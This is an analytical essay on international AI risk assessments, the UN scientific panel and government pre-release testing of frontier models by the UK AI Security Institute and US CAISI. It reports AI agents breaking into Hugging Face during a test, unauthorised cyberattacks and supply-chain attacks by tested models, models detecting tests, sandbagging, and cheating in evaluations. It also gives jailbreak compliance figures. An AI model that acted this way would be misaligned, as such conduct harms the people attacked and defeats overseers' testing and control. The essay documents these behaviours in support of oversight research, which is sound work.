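The Safety Report dates from a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. According to *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024), 28 countries and the European Union backed a British plan for a "state of the science" report on advanced AI, initially with a one-year mandate. The UK government chose Bengio to lead it.

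The second full edition appeared in February 2026. As Bengio, Clare and colleagues explain in *International AI Safety Report* (2026), more than 30 people wrote it and had full discretion over its content, though Bengio had ultimate responsibility. Specialists from outside the team read the early drafts. The writers then combined these into one text and sent it to three sets of reviewers:

- an Expert Advisory Panel, whose members governments and international organisations had nominated;
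- senior advisers, most of them well-known academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Daron Acemoglu;
- civil society groups and 18 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

The writers used the comments "where appropriate", so a company could point out a mistake about its own product but could not insist on a change. Industry engineers had a much stronger position on the ozone panels, where they wrote the reports. The IPCC publishes reviewers' comments and the authors' replies, so anyone can check what reviewers asked for. Bengio and colleagues do not mention publishing either in their account of the process. Without these records, it is harder for outsiders to tell whether a company got a passage softened.

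Governments also have less power over the International AI Safety Report than over the IPCC's summary, which delegates approve line by line. The Expert Advisory Panel gives only technical feedback and cannot insist on a deletion. The drawback is that governments have not committed themselves to anything. According to its disclaimer, the report does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it.

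Under the procedures on the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024) page, the writers should explain where and why experts disagree, and can note dissenting views if differences remain. Ireland's representative used this option in 2024 to record a concern that the tone of the interim report was "excessively negative" (quoted by Pouget and colleagues).

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, runs the secretariat with Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded. Nine of the 14 people named in the 2026 report's secretariat work for the British institute. The British government also owns the copyright. Pouget and colleagues criticised the government for setting the original procedures alone. However, the writers control the text, which makes it difficult for Britain to use its position to change a finding.

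The United States is not on the published list of countries that nominated advisers in 2026, though its government has more influence than any other over the leading AI developers, whose products the report covers. The list has 29 countries, including China, and three international bodies. It is probably complete, since the stated total is "over 30". Several writers and senior advisers do work at American universities, and American companies reviewed the draft.

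### From the interim report to "emerging risks"

Bengio's team published an interim report in May 2024 and the first full report in January 2025. Two shorter updates followed in autumn 2025, one mainly on new capabilities and the other on safeguards, so that readers did not have to wait a year for new information.

The first full report covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage as well as the dangers of the most advanced systems. The 2026 edition dropped those four subjects to concentrate on "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of what AI can do. Examples include help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and loss of control over AI systems. It kept some wider effects, such as those on jobs, and added forecasts and four scenarios for 2030, which range from stagnation to much faster progress.

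Pouget and colleagues had thought even the interim report was narrow. It left out facial recognition and recommendation algorithms, which already affected a great many people, and the benefits of AI, which many governments cared about at least as much as the risks. They did not want Bengio's team to cover all this, and instead proposed a broad report from the UN alongside a quick, narrow one by independent scientists. By 2026 the UN panel existed, and Bengio and colleagues cited it as a reason for narrowing their scope. Dividing the work this way is sensible, provided that officials read both reports.

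### The evidence dilemma

Officials deciding whether to regulate AI face what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. A rule made too early may be useless or harmful, and hard to repeal, but if officials wait for conclusive evidence, people may suffer harm that a rule would have prevented. Regulators of CFCs and pesticides faced the same dilemma, but AI models change much faster than the chemistry of the stratosphere, while studies of how a technology affects people are no faster than before.

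AI companies have already had to make decisions without knowing whether a danger was real. In 2025 several of them tested new models before release and could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, so they released the models with additional safeguards.

Better tests would ease the dilemma, but test results are a poor guide to what happens once people use a model. In one study that the Safety Report cites, researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice or agreeing with conspiracy theories, yet they scored about as well as before on standard tests. Models also distinguish tests from real use more often than they used to, and one that behaves well only when it detects a test would pass and still be dangerous.

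A company that delays a release for more testing may also lose customers to a less careful rival. Many of the possible harms would fall on people who are neither its customers nor its shareholders, so it has less reason than society does to prevent them. Bengio and colleagues point out that these problems would remain even if the evidence were good.

The Safety Report makes no policy recommendations, so it leaves governments to judge which mistake would be worse. But it deliberately concentrates on the risks scientists know least about. A reader who learns mainly about severe and uncertain dangers may well become more willing to act early, which is probably what worried the Irish representative.

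### What developers know and do not disclose

Companies already hold some of the missing evidence. Developers know what data they trained a model on, what safety problems came up during development and how the model did in internal tests, but they keep much of this to themselves. Bengio and colleagues call this gap between what developers and assessors know an information asymmetry.

Companies have legitimate reasons to keep training data secret, such as protecting intellectual property and keeping models secure, but secrecy can also hide the use of copyrighted material. Researchers have found that removing certain material from the training data can prevent a model from learning dangerous facts about biological threats. Outsiders who cannot find out what a company included or removed therefore lack a useful clue to what its model may be able to do.

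Scientists who distrust a published result would normally repeat the work, but that is too expensive when it means developing a leading AI model, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and at that rate the largest training runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Companies also have internal models that are more capable than the ones they sell, so an outside researcher may be testing an outdated model. Researchers who study chatbots' effects on users also rarely get access to real conversations.

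Pouget and colleagues noted that the interim version of the Safety Report had no mechanism for using proprietary or classified data. A reviewer from OpenAI could tell the report's writers that a sentence was wrong, but had no duty to tell them what the company's unpublished tests had found. Pouget and colleagues also saw a conflict between rigour and timeliness. Assessors who insist on peer-reviewed research exclude the newest information from industry, but if they accept what companies offer, commercial interests may affect what they see.

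The International AI Safety Report's writers use published work but do not require it to be peer reviewed. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) reports that they judge a source by its originality, its impact and how openly it describes its methods and limitations. Because they do not wait for peer review, they can cite a study within weeks of its release, but they have to do some of the checking that referees would otherwise have done.

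Access has improved in some respects. Several developers have released powerful models whose parameters anyone can download and study, and a few jurisdictions now require companies to report on their safety practices or incidents. Bengio and colleagues thought it was too early to say how useful these rules would be.

### How quickly the evidence ages

The 2026 report draws on evidence published before December 2025. It says that by then AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier.

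METR, an American research organisation, measures how long a task can be before a model fails too often. Its stricter measure requires the model to succeed 80 per cent of the time, which is a reasonable reading of the Safety Report's word "reliably". In May 2026 METR's figure by this measure was over three hours, about six times the half-hour given in the Safety Report three months earlier. At the pace the report had recorded, roughly a tripling every year, a sixfold rise would have taken about 20 months.

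METR had changed its set of test tasks in the meantime, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. The new tasks may explain some of the increase, but probably not all of it. An official who read the Safety Report in May would have greatly underestimated what the best models could do, even though its writers had made no mistake.

Old figures also keep circulating. When Daystar University in Kenya presented the report in September 2026, The Standard's *AI outpaces regulation as risks grow, report warns* repeated the report's figure of at least 700 million weekly users of leading AI systems. The UN panel had by then put weekly users of conversational AI at more than one billion.

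In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems lacked the capabilities for "loss of control", which they defined as AI operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. That summer, AI agents in a test by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* quotes Bengio as saying that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had now occurred together in a real system. OpenAI contained the agents, so the February statement is still correct under its own definition. But a minister who had read it as reassurance about 2026 would not have expected an incident this serious.

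Other parts of the Safety Report should stay accurate longer. Companies' reasons for secrecy and haste change slowly, and so does scientists' inability to explain why a model gives a particular answer. The statements that need a date are mostly those about what models can and cannot do.

### Can anyone calculate the risk?

The Safety Report gives no estimate comparable to the Reactor Safety Study's figure of one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years. Jackson, Raman and colleagues held a workshop with 22 experts on AI, cybersecurity and risk analysis, and in September 2026 published *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which examines why such a figure is so hard to produce. The European Union's code of practice for developers of advanced AI calls for "state of the art" risk modelling, but the paper found no agreement about what the state of the art is.

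The Reactor Safety Study was one inspiration for assessing AI risks, despite doubts that its methods would transfer easily. An engineer can list the pumps and valves in a reactor and ask how each might fail. A general-purpose AI model has no comparable list, because people use it for almost anything and its internal workings are poorly understood. One database of AI risks has about 1,600 entries, many of them overlapping. Under a recent adaptation of the reactor methods, assessors therefore trace how harm could occur, place each risk in a broad band instead of giving one number, and record their assumptions.

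Jackson and colleagues compared two more ambitious proposals. In the first, analysts write out a scenario step by step, such as a criminal using AI to attack a power company, and estimate the likelihood and severity of the harm. The second uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. Its designers want to use it to set thresholds for intolerable risk.

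Analysts also have to allow for links between the stages of an attack. An attacker skilled enough for the first stage is more likely to manage the next, so treating the stages as independent underestimates the chance that an attack succeeds, just as treating the failures of two backup pumps in a reactor as independent underestimates the chance that both fail. With a Bayesian network, analysts have to state such links explicitly, and they can then update the estimate using new test results or incidents.

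The weak point of both proposals is the source of their numbers. Rasmussen's team could borrow failure rates from other industries, but few records exist of AI-assisted attacks on power companies. Analysts have to rely on expert estimates, which experts find hard to calibrate well. Jackson and colleagues list validation as an open question. For now, such models are probably more useful for comparing safeguards than for estimating how likely a catastrophe is. The Reactor Safety Study was also better at ranking accidents than at predicting their total.

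### Forty experts at the UN

The UN panel grew out of an advisory body the Secretary-General set up in 2023 and a digital agreement member states adopted in 2024. The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* calls the negotiations over the panel's terms, led by Costa Rica and Spain, "arduous". The General Assembly created the panel by consensus on 26 August 2025, according to the United Nations, and asked it for an annual report on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI. Like the Safety Report, the panel reviews existing research and does not do its own.

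The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members from 37 countries. Bengio co-chairs it with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate. The panel first met on 3 March 2026 and released its preliminary report on 1 July. Its *Preliminary Report* page lists the seven areas the panel had to cover in those four months, including the economy, security, human rights, child safety, and uses of AI in health and farming.

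The UN panel's report centrally warned that safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. It also described the evidence dilemma in much the same terms as the Safety Report. The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, cited the report's figures that the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15 per cent. The report linked chatbots that reinforce users' existing beliefs to several severe mental health incidents, some of them fatal.

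Ressa told reporters that the panel had required broad scientific consensus before it included a finding. This requirement makes each finding harder to attack, but it is hard to reconcile with the panel's mandate to document disagreements between scientists as well as agreement. It also encourages the restraint that Brysse and colleagues called "erring on the side of least drama".

The panel's independence has also been questioned. Members serve three-year terms independently of any government, institution or company, according to *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*, an article in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. One member, Joelle Barral, is an executive at Google DeepMind, so the rule evidently means that members speak for themselves but can still have an employer with an interest in the findings. In September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest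 After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. A tie to a donor does not show that anybody changed a finding. The ozone panels had far more industry members but could balance opposing interests, whereas all AI developers have some interest in light regulation.

### What governments did with the UN report

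The panel intended the report as a common scientific starting point for the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The UN sent it to all 193 member states less than a week before the meeting, so few delegations can have had time to study it closely.

At the General Assembly in September, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, counted 135 countries that mentioned AI in their speeches, up from about 50 in 2025 and three in 2017. In an interview with Goldberg in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*, he attributed governments' concern to incidents in which AI models had hacked into websites, and did not credit the panel's report.

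On 21 September the panel published its first thematic brief, a short paper on the Hugging Face break-in. The brief warned that the traditional way of safeguarding AI was "unravelling". On the same day 22 countries, led by Finland and Norway, declared that AI must remain under human direction and called on UN members to explore creating an international institution for AI. Such a declaration takes more than a day to draft, so the brief is very unlikely to have prompted it, though the panel's earlier work may have helped.

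The United States and China were less interested in a UN solution. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #82* reports that President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI. China's ambassador called for more cooperation and criticised countries that try to keep a technological lead through monopoly. Days later the two governments agreed to hold their own talks about AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents to each other. Companies in the two countries develop almost all the leading models, so an agreement between the two governments could achieve more than a UN declaration without them.

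In November the UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. The organisers did not try to negotiate formal rules. At the end, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*, Secretary-General António Guterres called on member states to begin discussions on a shared framework for managing AI risks. Four months earlier, in July, his message to governments had been "Do not wait".

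The panel plans further briefs and consultations. Its next annual report, which should be fuller, is meant to inform a second Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027.

### The argument over an "IPCC for AI"

After the Bletchley summit, Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced an advisory panel for AI modelled on the IPCC. *Creating An IPCC For AI Would Be A Historic Mistake*, an article from the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute in Washington, objected that the IPCC is too pessimistic, that its scientists feel pressure to conform, and that governments can stack the author teams with people who share their views.

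The IPCC's record only partly supports this. Its 2007 report exaggerated the melting of Himalayan glaciers but left faster ice flow out of its main range for sea level, so it was not consistently pessimistic. The worry about conformity is better founded, as the ice-sheet case showed. Stacking is a real danger when one official picks all the authors, as Chris Wright did for the US Energy Department's climate report. Governments have little opportunity to stack the Safety Report, because the advisers they nominate cannot change the text.

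People who want an international assessment disagree about how closely governments should be involved. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments need assessments that take political realities into account, while scientists need freedom from political influence to be credible. He argues that a panel loses its authority if it fails to balance these needs.

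Pouget and colleagues doubted that one body could both report quickly and involve governments in the writing. They wanted governments to help write the UN report, as they do at the IPCC, because officials who have argued over a finding are more likely to act on it. They accepted that this would be slow and counted on the separate report by independent scientists to be faster. They also warned that a UN report led by scientists alone might weaken the treatment of AI's risks without gaining the political benefits of UN involvement.

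The UN chose something close to this. Independent experts write its report, so governments now receive two assessments by scientists and have formal ownership of neither. This allowed the panel to report within four months of its first meeting. Line-by-line approval would probably have taken much longer, and American and Chinese delegates seem unlikely to agree on a sentence about who controls the world's computing power. The events of the autumn suggest that Pouget and colleagues were right about the drawback, since Trump could reject international control of AI without having to explain why his own officials had approved the evidence for it.

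Governments can contribute without being allowed to edit the text. In The Global Observatory, Eleonore Fournier-Tombs of the UN University described how countries assess their own nuclear safety and report the results to the International Atomic Energy Agency. National AI institutes could do something similar for the panel. This might also give the panel evidence that companies do not publish, if the institutes were free to share it. But self-assessments vary in quality and often arrive late, and the UN panel found that many countries lack the expertise to evaluate the most advanced models.

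Even when a report doesn't need government approval, publishing it quickly leaves outside experts less time to find mistakes. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed that working groups publish reports twice a year, as well as special reports on urgent topics, and release them first as preliminary drafts. Officials would get the findings quickly and know that corrections might follow. But labeling a report a draft helps only if the people who use it take the label seriously. The EPA relied on the Energy Department's climate report even though the department had called it a draft.

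Critics of the UN panel's first report complained most about false consensus. Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* argued that the report smoothed over disputes and admitted only that "no member endorses every point". Readers can't learn from that statement what the members disagree about. The article added that forty experts from many disciplines were bound to disagree, and that a scientific panel is valuable because it can show where they do.

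The panel's definition of AI shows that agreed wording can look neutral and still favour one side. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) compared it with earlier definitions from the OECD and the European Union and found that it gave less prominence to the people who design AI systems. Omitting the designers may have made the definition easy for everyone to accept, but lawmakers tend to copy definitions, and this one could make it harder to say who is responsible. Salvaggio may overestimate how much one definition matters, since the panel's report plainly attributes harm mainly to decisions about design and deployment.

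The panel's co-chairs have a reasonable defence. Ressa presented the consensus rule as deliberate caution in a field where every claim will come under attack. The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks* reported that in September Bengio distinguished what scientists know about AI's dangers from what they can only "plausibly extrapolate", and said that experts still disagree about the second. A report could usefully make this distinction explicit, as the IPCC did for sea level in 2021.

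Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher who helped write the 2026 Safety Report, thinks that genuine consensus needs its own process. He considers the Safety Report the best available collection of evidence, but says its writers report existing agreement and do not try to create it. IPCC authors meet repeatedly over several years to argue out their differences. Bommasani proposed that NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, organise something similar. It drew more than 16,000 people in 2024, so it could involve far more scientists than a panel of 40. He conceded that the conference depends heavily on AI industry money, but thought conflict-of-interest rules could deal with this. That seems optimistic, given how much trouble the UN panel has had over weaker ties.

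Before the UN panel existed, he warned that several competing attempts at consensus could fragment the field. So far, too much overlap looks like the greater danger. Bengio leads both assessments, and Mila reports that several members of its community worked on the UN report and also supplied part of the Safety Report's secretariat. Pouget and colleagues had recommended coordinating the two, and shared staff make that easier. But when the reports agree, a government should not treat them as two independent opinions.

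## Government tests of AI models in Britain and the United States

The International AI Safety Report can cite only what other people have found and disclosed. Britain and the United States also employ staff who test AI models themselves, often before release and sometimes with the safeguards removed. In Britain they work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), and in the United States at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Both bodies need the developer's agreement to get access to an unreleased model.

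### The agreements

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it in February 2025. The American institute announced its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. The institute has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk, a news service on government technology. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's agreements as voluntary.

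On 5 May 2026 CAISI added testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the institute had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some on models that were still unreleased. The agreements cover tests before and after release and allow work in classified settings. Experts from other agencies can take part through a task force on AI and national security.

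NIST's announcement mentions no minimum testing time and no power to stop a release. It also names CAISI as industry's main point of contact within the government, so the same office tests the companies' products and helps the companies deal with Washington.

### What a test involves

AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, is still the fullest official account of how to run such a test. AISI wants both the version of each model that the developer plans to release and a "helpful only" version without the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. Testers use the helpful-only version to find out what the model can do, and the release version to find out how well the safeguards work. With only the release version, they could mistake a refusal for an inability. CAISI says developers often supply models with reduced or removed safeguards.

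AISI also asks for permission to train the model further on particular tasks, since a determined attacker might do the same, and for regular technical discussions with the company's own testers. It then uses several methods:

- Automated tests put large numbers of questions to the model, and another model marks the answers against experts' criteria.
- In agent tests, the model gets software tools and a task with many steps, such as breaking into a practice computer.
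- Specialists try to get help with something harmful, as a criminal might.
- In uplift studies, people attempt a task with the model's help, and testers compare them with people who have only existing tools such as internet search.

Uplift studies come closest to measuring the danger, but they are slow, and a developer close to release may not wait. AISI therefore planned to start with automated tests, which take one to two weeks including writing the report, and to do more testing only if the results were worrying. The most thorough tests can take several more weeks. To save time, the institute writes its methods and a draft report before it receives the model. This also makes it harder to choose a flattering analysis afterwards. The institute has considered testing similar models that are available earlier, but it would then have to show that they were similar enough.

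AISI and the developers whose models it tests both keep some information secret. AISI uses code names for companies and for each test, and restricts access to named staff. In return, it wants developers to promise not to log its tests, because a company that kept the questions could prepare its next model for them. AISI reports its results to the developer before release so that the company can strengthen its safeguards. It does not reveal its full methods, and in 2024 it was still working out how to tell developers about findings that affect national security. OpenAI has published the confidentiality and publication terms it uses with outside testers.

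Access is voluntary, so a developer can refuse to cooperate and still sell its product, which a pesticide maker cannot do. It can also offer less time for testing or an older version of the model. The institute can decline to publish. AISI does not certify any model as safe because it considers the science too immature.

### A 32-step attack

In April 2026 AISI published its tests of Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had announced the model on 7 April and given it to selected organisations so they could find and fix weaknesses in important software.

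The most demanding test that Mythos Preview passed was "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It finished an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

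The result could overstate or understate how often a real attack would succeed. Nobody was defending the network, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so a well-run company would be harder to attack. But AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), and performance was still improving at that limit. An attacker who could pay for more tokens might succeed more often.

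AISI concluded that the model could at least attack small, weakly defended networks once somebody had given it access. This finding describes a hazard, but to estimate the risk, officials would also need to know how many attackers could get such a model and how many companies have networks as weak as the simulated one.

### What changed in May

The next month AISI reported results for a newer checkpoint, a later saved version of the same model. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, it completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. AISI gave these counts without a margin of error, but a standard formula supplies one:

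| Model | Attacks completed | 95 per cent interval for the true success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April test | 3 of 10 | 7 to 65 per cent |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7 to 65 per cent |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 26 to 88 per cent |

The calculation treats each attempt as independent, with the same chance of success. If the true success rate were 7 per cent, about one in 40 tests of ten attempts would produce three or more successes. If it were 65 per cent, three or fewer successes would be about as rare. Any rate between the two is reasonably compatible with the April result.

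The intervals for the two versions overlap between 26 and 65 per cent. Overlap does not prove that the versions were equally good, so a direct comparison helps. The two versions succeeded in nine of 20 attempts in total. If those successes were distributed randomly among the attempts, one version or the other would get at least six of them 37 per cent of the time. The apparent doubling could therefore easily be due to chance.

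Other evidence makes it more likely that the improvement is real. The newer version also completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on industrial equipment that no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen sets of cybersecurity tests and found that the early version was very close to GPT-5.5, while the newer one was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. That is better evidence than ten attempts on one network, although the combined score partly reflects the same AISI tests.

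Epoch AI identifies the stronger version as the one that Anthropic's partners received on 7 April. If so, AISI's April post described a weaker model than the one already in use under the same name. An official who read that Mythos Preview could not complete "Cooling Tower" would have had accurate information about the weaker version, not the one in use. AISI concluded that a later version of a model can change AISI's estimates without any new release. To be useful, a test result needs a version and a date as well as the model's name, and somebody has to repeat the test when the developer changes the model.

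### A trend that outgrew its test

AISI also combines its results to show how fast AI is improving. Its first Frontier AI Trends Report, published in December 2025, drew on two years of evaluations. For cybersecurity, the institute uses the same kind of measure as METR uses for programming: the length of the tasks, in a human expert's working time, that a model can complete with 80 per cent reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February it had revised the figure to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

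AISI checked whether the February estimate depended on any one model. When each model was left out in turn, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The choice of tasks is a bigger problem. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, a fortieth of what it had for the network attack. The test could therefore no longer measure how much better the model was. Officials can be fairly confident that progress is fast, but should not plan around a particular doubling time.

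### DeepSeek and models that anyone can download

A government does not need permission to test a model with open weights, whose parameters the developer has published for anyone to download. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation comparing three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American models on 19 sets of tests. CAISI found the Chinese models less capable, especially at programming and cybersecurity.

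It also found DeepSeek's models easier to misuse. When testers used a common method of getting round safeguards, one DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American reference models. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the results as proof that American AI was far ahead and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous.

Some open-source developers replied that CAISI had found no hidden spying in the models, and that people can run a downloaded model on their own computers without sending data to China. They also objected that weak safeguards are common in open models from any country. These replies weaken Lutnick's conclusion but do not undermine CAISI's measurements. Weak safeguards against criminal use are a reason for caution with any model, but they do not show that it serves a foreign government.

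CAISI belongs to a department that promotes American industry, so it had an interest in the result. But critics could download the same models and repeat much of the work, which they cannot do with an unreleased model from OpenAI or Anthropic.

British tests support part of the American finding. In July 2026 AISI reported that the newer DeepSeek V4-Pro and another Chinese open model, GLM-5.2, performed about as well on cybersecurity as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Also in July 2026, AISI and CAISI jointly found that a third Chinese model, Kimi K3, trailed the American leaders. If the gap remains a few months, keeping a dangerous closed model from the public gives defenders only about that long before a comparable model is free to download.

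### When a model notices the test

The Safety Report noted that models can behave differently when they detect a test. A model that hides an ability during a test will look less capable than it is. AISI warned in 2024 that future models might be manipulated to fail particular tests. In late 2025, it published a study of ten methods for detecting deliberate underperformance.

Cheating can also make scores too high. In July 2026 AISI reported finding it in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A completed attack is still better evidence than a refusal if testers have read the records and ruled out a shortcut. No comparable check can show that a well-behaved model would behave the same way outside the test.

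Testing can cause harm, so a government that asks for models without safeguards has to provide its own protection against them. AISI disclosed later in the year that agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. In October it examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they trust. By then, AISI had also described changes to the security of its tests and said that more work remained.

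### Who used the results

Developers' fixes are the easiest use of these tests to trace. In 2025 CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. British testers also sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. NIST says its agreements are meant to encourage voluntary improvements of this kind.

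In Britain, AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises businesses. After the April test, AISI advised installing security updates, controlling access to systems and keeping good logs. This advice is sensible whether the model succeeds in three attempts or six, so the wide margin of error did little harm. The margin would matter much more if a minister had to decide whether to block a release.

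AISI did not report in either of its posts on Mythos Preview that anyone had delayed or restricted the model because of its findings. Anthropic had already limited access before AISI published the results, though the company may have seen them privately earlier.

In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine leading models before release. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a law firm's account, interprets this as a reaction to the cybersecurity risks of frontier models but does not link it to a particular test. The American government's main response to evidence of danger was therefore to arrange more testing.

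### Does voluntary access make testers dependent?

A tester who needs a company's permission has a reason to stay on good terms with it, even if the company makes no threats. An institute that hopes to receive the next model may avoid embarrassing the developer, or accept two weeks of testing when it needs six. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports concern among researchers that leading developers have too much influence over independent reviews, because they restrict publication and control access to sensitive information.

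AISI responds that it is independent because it has no commercial stake and chooses for itself which risks to examine. It also finds cooperation useful, because developers can explain how their models work and act on what testers find. Its publications support the claim of independence fairly well. In September 2026, for example, it reported that in simulations OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models had. An institute afraid of losing access to models would have had good reason not to publish that finding.

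This record is less reassuring about which version of a model the institute receives. AISI can be free to criticise a model and still have been given an early version of it, as happened with Mythos Preview, though there was no sign of bad faith in that case. The ozone panels could have engineers from rival companies check one another's claims, but when an institute tests an unreleased model, no competitor is present to point out that a better version exists.

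CAISI also depends on politicians. Its renegotiated agreements follow the directives of the commerce secretary, who publicly celebrated its findings about a foreign competitor. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, emphasises independent and rigorous measurement. CAISI could help support that claim by publishing enough detail for others to repeat its tests, but secrecy agreements and classified work make this difficult for the most advanced American models.

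### Evaluators inside the companies

Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that a test of the finished model could not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It added that many risks depend on how a company monitors its models, which nobody can learn from the model alone. Apollo wanted outside evaluators to work inside the companies with the same access as employees.

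In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to admit such evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI also promised "employee-like access". Anthropic acted first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving this access to a team from METR.

Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company computers and access to internal tools broadly comparable to what its own risk assessors have. They can publish without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic may remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data and some details of a model's design, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

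METR is the only evaluator with such broad rights. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes two lower tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but can publish freely, while those in the lowest, including the biosecurity group SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish. Anthropic compared the arrangement to inspectors that regulators place in large banks, but a bank, unlike Anthropic, cannot choose its inspectors or decide how much they see.

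OpenAI's programme, announced on 16 November, is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

- Apollo will look for models that secretly work against their developers' intentions, and ask whether existing safeguards would detect them.
- METR will examine the behaviour and monitoring of models in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error.
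- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will publish its findings too.

The projects are short. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay.

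Several researchers thought this fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told the American broadcaster NPR that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

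Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, called the promise "an awkward overpromise". OpenAI had recently fired him and two other safety employees, so he may hold a grudge, but he also knew better than most what investigators need.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to other employees and can publish once OpenAI has removed confidential information. Apollo also secured the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers can at least find out what the evaluators were not allowed to see.

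In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators and thought OpenAI had plausibly met its commitments to the White House, but not Altman's earlier pledge. That seems fair. All the embedded evaluators named so far work for private organisations, so governments will learn what these evaluators find mainly from what they publish.

### The White House accord

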